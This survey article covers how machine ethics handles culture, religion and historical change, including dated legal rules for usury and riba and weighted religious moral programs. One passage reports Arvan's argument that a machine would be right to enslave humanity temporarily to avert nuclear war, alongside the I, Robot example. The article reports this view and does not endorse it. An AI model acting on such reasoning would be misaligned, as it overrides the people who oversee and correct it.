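# Culture, religion and historical change in machine ethics

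## What culture and time change for a machine that judges right and wrong

Machine ethics is the attempt to build systems that represent or apply moral norms when they judge or act. Such a system may be a robot, a program that advises doctors, or a chatbot that answers a question about a family quarrel. Moral norms differ between communities and change over time, so builders must decide whose norms to use, and from what period. The field is small and fairly young. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched eight databases for machines that had been built, or described in enough detail to build, and found 49 papers on 48 machines.

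### Kinds of ethical machine

Many machines have moral effects without containing any ethics. The philosopher James Moor proposed a scale of four levels in 2006, and surveys of the field still use it:

- An ethical-impact agent does good or harm simply by being there. Moor's example is the robot camel jockey, which replaced enslaved child jockeys in Qatar.
- An implicit ethical agent behaves well because its designers left it no other way to behave. A cash machine pays out the right sum, but nothing in its program represents honesty.
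- An explicit ethical agent represents moral principles and works from them to a decision, much as a chess program represents the board and works out its moves.
- A full ethical agent can also justify its judgements, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will. So far only humans qualify.

The survey *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) covers only explicit agents, because machines do not yet think or behave like humans to any substantial extent.

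Within that group, the effect of culture and time depends heavily on how a norm gets into the machine. In a top-down system, the programmer writes the norm down before the machine handles any cases. Zhong and colleagues list systems that apply Kant's categorical imperative, the laws of war and the Highway Code. In a bottom-up system, the programmer supplies examples, often cases that people have already judged, and the machine fits a pattern to them. Vishwanath and Slavkovik point out in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* that both methods have a known weakness, since no set of rules covers every situation and nobody controls what a learning machine picks up. Hybrid systems combine the two methods. Stenseke argues for building moral machines from the bottom up in a 2025 thesis at Lund University.

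Someone who writes a rule for a machine can label it with the community and period it belongs to, and anyone can read and correct that label. A learned judgement has no place for such a label, so the builder can only test the finished system and infer whose judgement it reproduces and from what period.

### Norms, values and laws

A norm is a standard of conduct that members of a community hold one another to, whether or not it is legally required or morally right. A value is something people think worth having or protecting, such as honesty, health or loyalty to kin. Values give people reasons to act but seldom settle what to do in a particular case. A law is a rule that a recognised authority has made and can enforce.

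Laws, social norms and values can easily differ. No law requires people to queue in a shop, but other customers will object to anyone who does not. A law may remain in force for decades after the public has stopped caring whether anyone obeys it. Two communities can both value respect for the dead, though one requires burial and the other cremation. A system that stores only values will not capture this difference. Storing only laws would leave out most of what people blame each other for.

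### Relativism and pluralism

The word "relativist" covers three separate positions, and a person can hold one without the others. A machine that answers differently for different cultures is therefore not necessarily relativist in all three senses.

Descriptive relativism is the claim that communities disagree at a basic level about right and wrong, even where they agree on the facts. If an anthropologist reports that one village expects widows to remarry and the next village forbids it, the report is evidence for descriptive relativism, but it doesn't show which village is right.

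Metaethical relativism holds that moral judgements are true or false only relative to the standards of a group or person. The American social scientist William Graham Sumner defended a strong version in *Folkways* (1906). He argued that custom entirely shapes what people consider right, and that no higher standard exists by which to judge one community's customs against another's.

Normative relativism holds that people ought to tolerate conduct that their own standards condemn. For example, a normative relativist might think arranged marriage is wrong but that outsiders should not oppose it where it is customary. Most philosophers deny that this view follows from metaethical relativism. If moral claims hold only relative to a group, then so does the claim that everyone should be tolerant.

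Moral pluralism holds that there are several basic values, or several reasonable moral outlooks, that cannot be reduced to one. On this view, a doctor who must choose between telling a frightened patient the truth and sparing her distress faces two real values, with no common unit to measure them. A pluralist can still say that slavery was wrong in every society that practised it.

A builder can start without settling all this. Recording that communities disagree commits the builder only to descriptive relativism. The builder takes on a larger commitment when the system presents a community's view as its own verdict instead of just reporting it.

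### What a verdict depends on

A moral verdict, V(*a*, *c*, *t*₁, *t*₂), depends on at least four things: the act *a*, the community *c* whose standards apply, the time *t*₁ of the act and the time *t*₂ of the judgement.

Suppose an American doctor in 1955 hides a cancer diagnosis from a patient, as many of his colleagues would have done. If he hides it for only one night, until the patient's daughter arrives, few people in any period would object. In a community where doctors tell the family first and leave it to them whether to tell the patient, hiding the diagnosis may be a duty. If he hides it in 2025, he breaks a norm of his profession. Doctors today may also condemn the original 1955 concealment, although the doctor's own colleagues approved of it.

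A verdict can vary in these ways without implying relativism. If V stands for a community's opinion, its variation is a documented fact. If V stands for the correct verdict, it is disputed whether the dates and the community belong in the formula, except where they change the facts of the case.

A machine adds a fifth item, the date of the data, which is when people produced the material the system learned from. This date can differ from both of the others. If a builder collected doctors' opinions in 2019 and a user asks a question in 2026, the user gets the verdict of 2019, usually with no notice of its age. If the builder had used medical textbooks from the 1950s, the user would get something like the verdict of 1955. When a system learned from a large collection of web pages and books, its data spans decades, and recent years probably count most because people have put so much more text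 online.

Vishwanath and Slavkovik note that retraining a machine on changed values takes newer data, new evaluators, new measures and more energy. They add that somebody must decide whether and when to retrain, and that it is an open question who should decide.

### An employer of children in 1890

Suppose that in 2026 a user asks a system whether a mill owner did wrong by employing ten-year-olds in 1890. This request contains at least three questions, and the user may have a fourth in mind.

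What people thought of child labour in mills in 1890 is a question for historians, and the answer depends on which people. Mill owners, parents who needed the wages, trade unionists and clergymen did not all agree, and the children left few records. Britain had set age limits for textile mills as early as 1833, so by 1890 the practice had long-standing critics as well as defenders, and it would be wrong to say that everyone accepted it. The system needs evidence from around the date of the act rather than modern opinion.

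Evidence about opinion in 1890 does not settle whether the act was wrong. Someone who believes in moral standards that hold for all communities will look at what the work did to the children. If it ruined their health and kept them from school, that person will call it wrong whatever the neighbours thought. Judging at a later date helps such a person only because more is now known about the harm. A metaethical relativist will first ask which standard the user means, and may answer that the act was wrong by the user's standard but not by the mill town's.

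A person can do wrong and deserve little blame for it if he could not have known better or had no real alternative. So in deciding how much to blame the mill owner, it matters whether he had heard the case against child labour, and whether he could have hired adults and stayed in business. It also matters whether he treated the children worse than other mill owners did, because the standards of 1890 cannot excuse an owner who fell short of them.

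If the user runs a workshop or buys from one, what they may do now depends on the law and norms of 2026 in the places concerned, not on the customs of 1890.

A system that returns a single label, "wrong" or "acceptable", cannot separate what people believed in the past from what is acceptable now. It may apply today's condemnation of child labour to 1890 and misreport what people believed then. Or it may learn from old texts that child labour was ordinary and pass that on as advice. The second mistake is more dangerous, but preventing it by making the system condemn everything would make the system useless to a historian.

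### Where the norms come from

Builders who have tried to account for culture, religion or historical change have obtained their norms in three ways. Some wrote them by hand, as rules with dates attached or as lists of numbers representing a religious tradition's priorities. Some asked large numbers of people to judge cases, then combined or compared the answers. Others had a system learn them from text. A language model, a program that learns to continue a passage of writing, learns moral opinions along with grammar, and one trained on old books may learn old opinions.

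How well a builder can date a moral view depends on its source. A person who writes a rule can state when it begins and when it lapses. A survey is dated by when people answered it, and it covers no other year unless somebody repeats it. Text has a publication date, but a book published in 1890 may defend the morals of 1840, and a reprint may carry the wrong year.

Surveys and other ways of collecting opinion are attractive when moral theories conflict. Vishwanath and Slavkovik find these methods much more common in AI alignment, the neighbouring field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, than in machine ethics, which draws on moral philosophy. They quote the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who sees the task as finding principles suited to a world of reasonable disagreement rather than identifying the one true theory and installing it. But if a system relies on consensus, someone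 has to decide which groups to count, and the values people agree on may change before the system is next updated.

No standard method exists for building culture or time into a moral machine. The attempts come from logic, psychology, computational history and research on language models, and they share few tests for comparing them. Zhong and colleagues call the approaches in the wider field "very diverse". Their scheme sorts systems by source of guidance, method of decision and form of evaluation, but has no category for the culture or period a norm comes from. Finished machines are also hard to classify. Tolmeijer and colleagues had two philosophers and a computer scientist identify the ethical theory each system used, and after several rounds the three still could not agree on four of the papers.

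### Predictable machines or changing norms

An early dispute was over whether an ethical machine should be predictable or leave room for the norms of its age to change. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are usually cited for predictability. In their 2014 handbook chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, they imagine a bank whose program for screening mortgages never sees the applicants' race but approves fewer and fewer black applicants. If the program is a neural network or a product of simulated evolution, finding out why may be almost impossible. But if it is a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of simple tests, an auditor may discover that it uses addresses in poor districts. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also argue that a program that takes over a social role should be predictable in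 the way the law is. Courts follow precedent, even where a better rule might be available, so that people can sign contracts knowing how a judge will read them.

Christopher Santos-Lang, a software designer, took the other side in a 2002 paper. He favoured neural networks and evolved programs, partly because he thought the norms of any age must be free to change. When he republished the paper with a short note, *Ethics for Artificial Intelligences* (2011), he wrote that readers had persuaded him that pessimism about the morals of learning machines is no better founded than pessimism about those of our own children.

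In his later paper *Our Responsibility to Manage Evaluative Diversity* (2014), Santos-Lang wants a mixture of four types of machine, rather than unpredictability in all of them. "Institutional" machines follow fixed rules, "gadfly" machines produce novelty at random, "negotiators" switch to whatever has worked best so far, and "relational" machines favour those closest to them. His book chapter *Moral ecology approaches to machine ethics* (2015) compares this mixture to a hospital where one nurse can specialise in personal care because other staff look after standards and costs.

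His evidence is weak. He relies on his own questionnaire of internet users in the United States and his own reading of eight religious and philosophical texts, including the New Testament, the Quran and the Analects. He finds the same six teachings in all eight, one of which is that inherited norms are probably imperfect. But he read the texts with a four-part scheme already in mind, which made him likely to find it in them.

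Bostrom and Yudkowsky are also closer to Santos-Lang than the usual summary suggests. Both sides worry about the freezing of norms, the risk that a system built on present norms makes them harder to change. In the final part of their chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask what would have happened if Archimedes had built a lasting artificial mind with the moral code of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. They think it might have been a very great tragedy, and they expect later generations to find moral faults in us that we do not notice.

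Predictability also leaves room for change. Courts sometimes overturn precedents and legislatures repeal statutes, and people can plan around both if they get notice. Bostrom and Yudkowsky reject random change. They argue that the Greeks could not have improved their ethics by rolling dice, since most random alterations to a moral code would be folly. Santos-Lang would answer that his gadflies never work alone. He describes a trading program that changes its own rules at random, tests the old and new versions in simulated trading, and discards whichever earns less.

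That program works because it can use profit to decide which version to keep. For norms, somebody would have to specify a measure to replace profit. Bostrom and Yudkowsky raise the same difficulty when they ask how a machine built by someone with no more moral insight than Archimedes could come to recognise later ethics as progress rather than undirected change. They leave the question as a challenge to the field, and Santos-Lang's mixture of machines does not supply a measure either.

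## Rules with dates: norms that begin, end and are repealed in a logic program

Legislatures change the law on known dates. Logicians who study law have found ways to write these changes into a program so that it can apply one year's rules to an act from another year. Most of their examples come from tax and criminal law, but programmers can write a religious ruling in the same form if they know when it began and what replaced it.

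### Rules, exceptions and priorities

A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides it. "People must keep their contracts" is defeasible, because a court will release someone who signed at the age of twelve. Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems*, a pair of papers from 2008, represent the law in a logic built for such rules. A program in this logic holds a set of facts, a set of rules and a list of priorities between rules. The rules come in three strengths:

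- A strict rule, A → B, proves B whenever A is beyond dispute.
- A defeasible rule, A ⇒ B, normally proves B, but a stronger rule can beat it.
- A defeater, A ⤳ B, never proves B. It only stops other rules from proving the opposite.

Governatori and Rotolo illustrate priorities with the water restrictions in South East Queensland in January 2007. Residents of odd-numbered houses could water their gardens on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays, and residents of even-numbered houses on Wednesdays, Fridays and Sundays. Three rules cover this:

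- *r*: ⇒ no watering
- *o*: odd number ⇒ watering
- *e*: even number ⇒ watering

The priorities depend on the day. On Mondays *r* beats both *o* and *e*, so nobody may water. On Tuesdays *o* beats *r*, but *r* still beats *e*.

Suppose the resident of number 7 wants to water on a Tuesday. The program searches for a rule in favour whose conditions hold, and finds *o*. It then searches for rules against, finds *r*, and checks whether a stronger rule overrides it. The resident may water because *o* overrides *r*. Without a priority between *o* and *r*, the program would draw no conclusion either way.

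### Adding dates

Governatori and Rotolo introduce time with an imaginary tax law. From 1 January, anyone whose taxable income for the previous year exceeds $100,000 pays a top rate of 50 per cent. On 15 February the legislature cuts the rate to 30 per cent. An employee above the threshold who files her return on 20 January faces the 50 per cent rate, but if she files after 15 February she faces 30 per cent on the same income.

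To handle this, each rule carries two dates:

(*r*: *A* ⇒ *B*)ᵗ @ *t*′

Here *t* is the time at which the rule is in force, and *t*′ is the version of the rule book someone consults. Each version has its own complete timeline, including the past. A judge in 2026 ruling on an act from 1900 looks up the rules that the 2026 version lists for 1900, so *t* corresponds to the date of the act and *t*′ to the date of the judgement. The programmer also marks each rule as transient, if it holds only at *t*, or persistent, if it stays in force until something ends it.

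Real statutes can have more dates than this. Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision*, distinguish four: when a norm joins the legal system, when it is in force, when it can be applied, and when its effects hold. The Italian parliament enacted its 2018 budget law on 23 December 2017, and the law came into force on 1 January 2018. One of its paragraphs became applicable only in 2019, while some of its tax effects held retroactively from December 2017.

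The law also contains rules for changing rules, which the logic represents as meta-rules. The conclusion of a meta-rule is a rule, such as "from 1 January 2011, rule *r* has no content". Meta-rules can conflict, so they need priorities too.

### Abrogation and annulment

The two timelines are needed because there are two ways to remove a rule. Abrogation ends a rule from that point on and normally leaves its past effects in place. Annulment also cancels the past effects, as if the rule had never been enacted. Parliaments usually abrogate a rule by passing a later act. Annulment is more typical of constitutional courts, when they find that a statute violated the constitution from the start.

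Tamargo and colleagues work through an Italian act of July 2008 that suspended criminal proceedings against the prime minister and three other office-holders during their terms. Under the penal code, a crime lapses after a certain time, but time doesn't count while proceedings are suspended. Suppose a prime minister faces a charge of taking bribes at the beginning of 2006, and the act is removed in 2011. If parliament abrogated it, time stopped counting in July 2008, so two and a half years have run. If the constitutional court annulled it, time never stopped counting, so about five years have run and his alleged crime is closer to lapsing, even though the annulled act had protected him.

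Governatori and Rotolo argue against having a program with a single timeline go back to 2008, delete the act and replay every later change, because the record would then contain two different versions of 2008. With two timelines, there is no contradiction when the 2010 version of the rule book lists the immunity as valid in 2009 and the 2011 version, after an annulment, does not.

Abrogation turns a rule into a "void" rule, which stays in the book but cannot be used to prove anything. Annulment replaces the rule with an "empty" rule, which means that the book has no such rule at that date. The program must then find and withdraw every conclusion that depended on the annulled rule, unless another rule independently supports it.

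Jurists disagree about which effects of a rule survive its abrogation. In Governatori and Rotolo's example, a person who earns less than 5,000 euros in 2006 counts as needy, and needy people may live in a council house for free. In 2007 the legislature retroactively abrogates that definition, sets a new limit of 3,000 euros and gives needy people medical aid. Some jurists would let a tenant who earns 4,000 euros keep her house but would not count her as needy in 2007, because that would also entitle her to medical aid. The program therefore has to record which later rules may use an old conclusion.

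Before they added time, Governatori and Rotolo tried belief revision, a general theory of how to add statements to a set of beliefs or remove them. One version gave absurd results. Removing the fact that a taxpayer had a high income left a law that made everyone pay the top rate. However, Rotolo (2010), in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic*, later found that, under some restrictions, a form of belief revision can capture significant aspects of both operations.

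### Lending at interest

Catholic and Islamic law both forbade interest on loans, and Catholic law later relaxed its ban. We assume throughout that the lender charges the rate civil law allows and has no special ground for compensation, such as a proven loss.

The Third Lateran Council of 1179 denied communion and Christian burial to notorious usurers. In 1745 Pope Benedict XIV confirmed, in the letter *Vix pervenit*, that a lender may not demand any gain for the loan itself, however moderate. In 1830, however, Pius VIII approved an answer to the bishop of Rennes that told confessors not to trouble people who lent at the legal rate, as long as those lenders would accept any final decision of the Holy See. Canon 1543 of the 1917 Code of Canon Law, in force from 19 May 1918, kept the principle that a loan in itself justifies no profit, but added that agreeing on legal interest was not in itself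 unlawful unless the rate was clearly excessive. The 1983 Code abrogated the 1917 Code and contains no such canon. It even requires those who manage church property to pay interest on loans when it falls due.

A programmer could write this history as follows:

- *c1*, from 1179: interest on a loan ⇒ forbidden
- *c2*, from 1830: interest at the legal rate ⤳ not forbidden
- *c3*, from 1918: interest at the legal rate, not clearly excessive ⇒ not forbidden; *c3* beats *c1*
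- *m1*, a meta-rule from 27 November 1983: ⇒ *c1*, *c2* and *c3* are void

A defeater suits the answer of 1830, because that answer protected the lender without declaring that he was right. The canon of 1918 made an exception to the old ban rather than repealing it, so the ban would have applied again if the programmer had voided only *c2* and *c3* in 1983.

In Islamic law the forbidden gain is called riba, which literally means "increase". Quran 2:275 forbids it, but lets people who stop keep what they have already gained. Verses 2:278–279 tell believers to give up any riba still outstanding and leave them their capital. According to the collection of reports by the ninth-century scholar Muslim, Muhammad announced the cancellation in his sermon at the Farewell Pilgrimage in 632, and started with the interest owed to his own uncle, al-Abbas. The verses are probably somewhat older than the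 sermon, but 632 will serve as the date:

- *i0*, Meccan custom before Islam: agreed interest ⇒ due
- *i1*, from 632: interest on a loan ⇒ forbidden
- *i2*, from 632, for earlier loans too: unpaid interest ⇒ not due; *i2* beats *i0*
- *i3*, from 632, for earlier loans: interest already received ⇒ the lender keeps it

| Community | Date of loan | Date of judgement | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
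| Catholic canon law | 1600 | 1600 | Forbidden | *c1* |
| Catholic canon law | 1600 | 1925 | Forbidden | *c1*; *c3* does not reach back |
| Catholic canon law | 1850 | 1850 | No verdict | *c2* blocks *c1* |
| Catholic canon law | 1925 | 1925 | Not forbidden | *c3* beats *c1* |
| Catholic canon law | 2026 | 2026 | No rule | *m1* |
| Meccan custom | 620 | 620 | Interest is due | *i0* |
| Islamic law | 620 | 633 | Unpaid interest cancelled, paid interest kept | *i2*, *i3* |
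| Islamic law | 2026 | 2026 | Forbidden | *i1* |

The lender of 1600 does not benefit from the change of 1918, because canon 10 of the 1917 Code made church laws apply only to the future unless they expressly covered the past. If Rome had annulled the old ban instead, the 1925 answer for his loan would be "no rule". The answer for the Meccan loan of 620 does change at a later date, because the new rule retroactively cancelled some effects of the old custom and left others in place, much as some jurists describe a retroactive abrogation.

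Two entries in the table can be disputed. No pope has withdrawn *Vix pervenit*, so Catholics can disagree about whether the moral teaching changed or only the law. Many Muslim jurists count bank interest as riba, and the Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah took that view in 1985. But in 2002 the Islamic Research Academy of al-Azhar, in Cairo, approved fixed returns on money people place with banks for investment.

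### Naskh

Islamic jurists had a theory of dated norms, called naskh, long before computer programs existed. It holds that a later revelation can replace an earlier ruling. Jurists usually base it on Quran 2:106, in which God promises to replace any verse he abrogates with something better or similar.

A standard example is the direction of prayer. Muslims in Medina prayed towards Jerusalem for about sixteen months, until a revelation changed the direction to Mecca. The ninth-century collector al-Bukhari reports that people worried about believers who had died before the change. They took comfort from verse 2:143, in which God promises not to let their faith go to waste. In the logicians' terms this is abrogation, not annulment, because the earlier prayers still counted.

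A verse can also stay in the Quran after its ruling has lapsed. Verse 2:240 provides for a widow's maintenance in her husband's home for a year, while 2:234 sets a waiting period of four months and ten days. Most jurists think that 2:234 replaced the one-year rule. Al-Bukhari reports that a companion asked the caliph Uthman why he kept 2:240 in the written text, and Uthman replied that he would not move anything from its place. On the jurists' reading, 2:240 is much like a void rule.

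The replacing verse appears before the one it replaces, because the Quran is not arranged in order of revelation. A programmer therefore has to take the dates from reports about when and why each verse was revealed. Jurists consider some of these reports more reliable than others.

Jurists disagree widely about which Quranic verses were abrogated. Some medieval lists contain more than two hundred. Al-Suyuti (d. 1505) accepted about twenty, and Shah Wali Allah of Delhi (d. 1762) accepted five. In the tenth century, Abu Muslim al-Isfahani denied that any verse had abrogated another. Even the widow's year is disputed, since the early commentator Mujahid thought that 2:240 still let her choose to stay for the full year.

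Part of the gap exists because early scholars often used "naskh" for any verse that limited another, while later ones reserved it for full replacement. A programmer has to choose between these meanings, because an exception leaves the general rule in force for all other cases, while a repeal ends the rule.

Jurists also disagree about the meta-rules. Al-Shafi'i, who died in 820, held that only the Quran could abrogate the Quran, while Hanafi jurists allowed a very widely transmitted report of the Prophet's practice to do so. When a general ruling comes after a specific one, Hanafis usually treat the general ruling as a replacement, while Shafi'is keep the specific one as an exception.

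In the classical theory, abrogation ended with the Prophet's death in 632, so no later authority can use it. The Sudanese reformer Mahmoud Mohammed Taha, whom the government executed in 1985, rejected this. He argued that many rulings from Medina suited the seventh century, and that Muslims should now return to the earlier and more general message from Mecca. A program could hold both his version of the rule book and the classical one, but the logic gives no basis for choosing between them.

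Dated rules keep the text, the exceptions and the disputed dates where a reader can inspect them. A builder who reduces a religious tradition to numerical weights loses most of this information.

### Norms that nobody enacted

Customs such as queueing have no date of enactment, and nobody repeals them when people stop following them. Even a written rule's date may be a poor guide to when people changed their minds. France legalised lending at interest in 1789, and Catholics there were already lending at the legal rate when the bishop of Rennes asked Rome about it. The canon came into force nearly ninety years after Rome answered him. A gradual change of opinion has no single date for a programmer to enter, and tracing it takes repeated surveys or dated texts.

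The start of a norm can be just as unclear. The bishops of 1179 complained that people practised usury although both the Old and New Testaments condemned it. By their reasoning, a loan at interest made in 1100 was already sinful, but the program above has no canon-law rule for that year.

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, avoid the problem by dating a norm from the moment someone states it. Their program, SocialBot, learns users' preferences in conversation and whom it may tell about them. Because this information is private, SocialBot assumes that sharing it is forbidden until the user allows it. For simple acts such as walking, Olson and colleagues think it more reasonable to assume that whatever the rules do not forbid is allowed. Reading canon law's present silence on legal interest as permission requires the same default.

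In Olson and colleagues' logic, the order of two statements matters only sometimes. Suppose Karli tells an agent to share her health conditions with her children, and later says, "Do not share my medical records." The ban overrides the earlier instruction because it covers everything the instruction covered, so the agent stops sharing her conditions with her children. If she had given the instruction about her children second, it would have been an exception to the ban. But a narrow ban limits a broad permission whichever came first. If a ban and a permission only partly overlap, the ban applies where they overlap.

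A Hanafi jurist would probably recognise the treatment of Karli's children, while a Shafi'i would expect the specific instruction to survive as an exception. People may also disagree, since Karli may have forgotten her children when she spoke, or she may have quarrelled with them.

Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot on 1,536 synthetic dialogues covering all the types of conflict, and it answered every one correctly. They had decided on the right answers themselves, so the test mainly shows that the program follows their logic, not that the logic matches what people mean. They point out that the test covered only one action, sharing preferences, and that the method follows one person's norms at a time, so it cannot weigh Karli's wishes against her husband's. An obligation such as "You must tell my children" also doesn't make the agent act. It only allows the agent to tell them when the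 question comes up.

### Words that change meaning

A rule's meaning can change while its wording stays the same. In 1179 "usury" could mean any charge for a loan, but today it usually means an excessive one. A program that stores the old rule but applies the modern definition will wrongly conclude that the medieval Church accepted moderate interest. Riba raises the same difficulty. Quran 3:130 forbids riba "doubled and multiplied", which some modern writers take to mean that only ruinous interest is wrong. Most jurists reply that 2:275 bans riba without that limit.

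Storing a dated definition with each rule would help, but someone still has to decide how much freedom the machine has to interpret it. Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, argues that every current way of programming ethics gives bad results here. He describes a trilemma:

- **Too strict.** If programmers fix the meaning of "harm" or "respect", the machine will act in ways that most people find inhuman. Suppose they interpret Kant's principle of respect for humanity as a ban on ever starting physical force. Then the machine may not drag someone off an unsafe bridge. Adding exceptions doesn't solve the problem, because people do not agree on the list.
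- **Too flexible.** If the machine may choose between meanings, it can talk itself into something terrible. In the film *I, Robot*, a computer that must not allow humans to come to harm decides to enslave them for their own protection.
- **Too unpredictable.** If the machine learns meanings from human behaviour, it will learn human failings as well. Because future machines may be better than people at thinking and predicting, they may make those failings worse.

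Arvan thinks that blocking the film computer's interpretation would make the machine too strict again. He believes the machine would be right to enslave humanity temporarily if that were the only way to stop a nuclear war that was about to kill everyone on Earth. Many readers will disagree, and that disagreement is part of his point.

His own proposal starts from psychology. He argues that people settle what moral words mean by imagining different pasts and futures ("mental time-travel") and by negotiating and renegotiating with each other in a six-step process. A machine with more processing power could simulate more possibilities, so he expects it to interpret moral words better than people do, even by people's own standards.

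Arvan's approach has several weaknesses. A lender who imagines the future may foresee that a borrower will be ruined, but still not know whether that makes the loan wrong or merely unlucky. The result of a negotiation depends on who takes part and how badly each side needs a deal, and a poor borrower in 1600 had little to bargain with. Arvan also relies on superior processing power to improve the machine's judgement, after warning that the same power would magnify the faults of a machine that learns from people. He would need to show why negotiation prevents this, since the machine would model its negotiations on human ones.

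The strict option is also less rigid than he suggests once rules have dates. A legislature that dislikes what a definition leads to can amend the definition from next year and leave old cases as they were. Such amendments don't produce agreement, but courts and parliaments regularly work without full agreement.

### Norms settled while the system runs

More recently, in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) propose leaving some norms open until the machine is in use. They discuss software that monitors its surroundings and adjusts its own behaviour, such as a drone that surveys the environment. The drone may never break aviation rules or other laws, which they call "hard ethics", a term from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. "Soft ethics" applies within those limits, where several choices are defensible. For example, more frequent flights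 produce better data but disturb wildlife and intrude on the people who live nearby.

Autili and colleagues want the drone to treat people's preferences about soft ethics as requirements that it keeps updating. Residents may object to cameras near their homes but not over a nature reserve, and conservationists may accept less disturbance in some seasons than in others. Designers would write "meta-requirements", which set out how the system collects preferences, detects conflicts and stays within the law, instead of fixing the answer in advance. Operators, residents and regulators, or programs acting for them, would then negotiate the trade-offs. The system would record the preferences and constraints behind each decision.

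Meta-requirements play roughly the same role as meta-rules in legal logic, but a parliament's procedure is much clearer, since everyone can tell when a bill has become law. The drone's designers would have to decide how many residents must complain before the norm changes, and whether complaints expire. They would also have to protect the system from people who send false complaints to keep the drone away. Autili and colleagues raise the problem of manipulation, and ask how to represent people who are affected but do not take part.

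The paper poses ten research questions but does not present a working system. Existing methods of automated negotiation deal mostly with prices, and nobody has shown that they would work when one party wants privacy and another wants to protect nesting birds.

The records would at least give informal norms the dates that customs lack. If the drone stored every version of its preferences, an auditor in 2030 could look up what residents had accepted in 2026. The designers would still have to decide whether a new objection only stops future flights, as an abrogation would, or also requires the operator to delete existing pictures, as an annulment would.

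## Religious traditions as lists of weights: the Christian, Islamic and East Asian moral machines

A builder can avoid dates, exceptions and priorities by turning a religion into a list of numbers. Each number is a weight that sets how much a value counts in an option's score, and the machine carries out the option with the highest score. *Can Generative AI Co-Evolve with Human Guidance and Display Non-Utilitarian Moral Behavior?* (Lahoz-Beltra, 2026) describes three such programs, one each for Christianity, Islam and a mixture of East Asian traditions. ChatGPT designed the programs and wrote the code under the guidance of Lahoz-Beltra, a biomathematician at the Complutense University of Madrid.

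Lahoz-Beltra thinks existing programs for moral dilemmas are too utilitarian because they optimize for the greatest good for the greatest number and neglect human dignity. He expects religious values to correct this, even after the builder has removed God from them. He leaves out Judaism because, he says, Christianity is a "spin-off" of it.

### The axes and their weights

The programs call each value a "moral axis". This table shows the Christian and Islamic weights for the dilemma discussed below, with one of the sources cited for each Christian axis:

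| Axis | Christian source | Christian weight | Islamic weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctity of life | Genesis 1:26–27 (humans in God's image) | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Avoid intentional harm | Romans 3:8 (no evil for the sake of good) | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Protect the vulnerable | Matthew 19:14 (welcoming children) | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Save more lives | Acts 2:44–47 (believers share their goods) | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Respect innocence | Proverbs 17:15 (condemning the innocent) | 1.5 | 1.8 |
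| Promote justice | Luke 4:18–19 (good news to the poor) | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Stewardship of property | Genesis 2:15 (tending the garden) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Compassion and mercy | None | 0.0 | 2.2 |

The sources cited for the Islamic axes are the Quran, a report of the Prophet's words and legal theorists such as al-Ghazali. The East Asian program has eight axes of its own, with weights in parentheses: reverence for life (2.8), respect for elders (2.5), avoiding harm (2.3), care for the young (2.0), collective harmony (1.8), moral purity (1.2), law and order (1.0) and respect for nature (0.6). Its sources include the Analects of Confucius, the Tao Te Ching and the Buddhist Dhammapada.

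ChatGPT selected the principles from religious texts, scholarly works and quotations on websites. The paper is less clear about who chose the weights. Lahoz-Beltra writes that "we assigned" them and that the Christian ones are based on the listed sources, but he doesn't show how any passage leads to a number. Nothing in Genesis, for example, supports a weight of 3.0 over 30. The passage from Acts describes believers who sold their possessions and shared the proceeds, which has little to do with how many people a car should save.

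The numbers also change between experiments without explanation. The Islamic weight for the sanctity of life is 3.2 in one set of dilemmas and 3.5 in another. The East Asian program starts with six axes and later has eight, and its weight for reverence for life rises from 2.0 to 2.8. Christianity gets zero for compassion in the table above, but its weight for mercy is 2.5, compared with 2.2 for Islam, in another set of programs that use quantum computing as a metaphor for moral uncertainty.

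### One child or five elderly criminals

To compare the traditions, Lahoz-Beltra gave all three programs an extreme dilemma, in which a car can save either one child or five elderly criminals. The programs score each option by the people it would save. Without the terms for pregnant and disabled people, who do not appear in this dilemma, and for property, the Christian formula is:

score = 3.0 × people
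 + 2.0 × (1.2 × children + 0.9 × elderly)
 + 1.5 × √people
 + 1.5 × (people − criminals)
 − 0.8 × criminals
 − 2 × 2.5

The last line is the penalty for intentional harm. It applies to both options, because saving either side means deliberately harming the other. The Islamic program uses the same formula with its own weights and adds 2.2 points per child for compassion. The published totals come out exactly if the property term is zero:

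| Term | Christian: child | Christian: five criminals | Islamic: child | Islamic: five criminals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctity of life | 3.0 | 15.0 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| Protect the vulnerable | 2.4 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 11.25 |
| Save more lives | 1.5 | 3.354 | 1.8 | 4.025 |
| Respect innocence | 1.5 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Promote justice | 0 | −4.0 | 0 | −10.0 |
| Compassion and mercy | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Avoid intentional harm | −5.0 | −5.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
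| **Total** | **3.400** | **18.354** | **6.300** | **16.775** |

The East Asian formula has different terms but a similar shape:

| Term | Child | Five criminals |
|---|---|---|
| Reverence for life | 2.8 | 14.0 |
| Respect for elders | 0 | 12.5 |
| Care for the young | 2.0 | 0 |
| Collective harmony | 1.8 | 4.025 |
| Law and order | 1.0 | 0 |
| Moral purity | 1.2 | 0 |
| Avoid harm | −4.6 | −4.6 |
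| **Total** | **4.200** | **25.925** |

All three programs save the five criminals. Lahoz-Beltra attributes this to the high value that each tradition places on human life, whatever a person has done. But the formulas multiply that value by the number of people, so they would favour the larger group even if the value were much lower. In the Christian program, the "sanctity of life" axis accounts for 12 points of the five criminals' lead of about 15. This axis is therefore a head count, the utilitarian feature the programs were supposed to correct.

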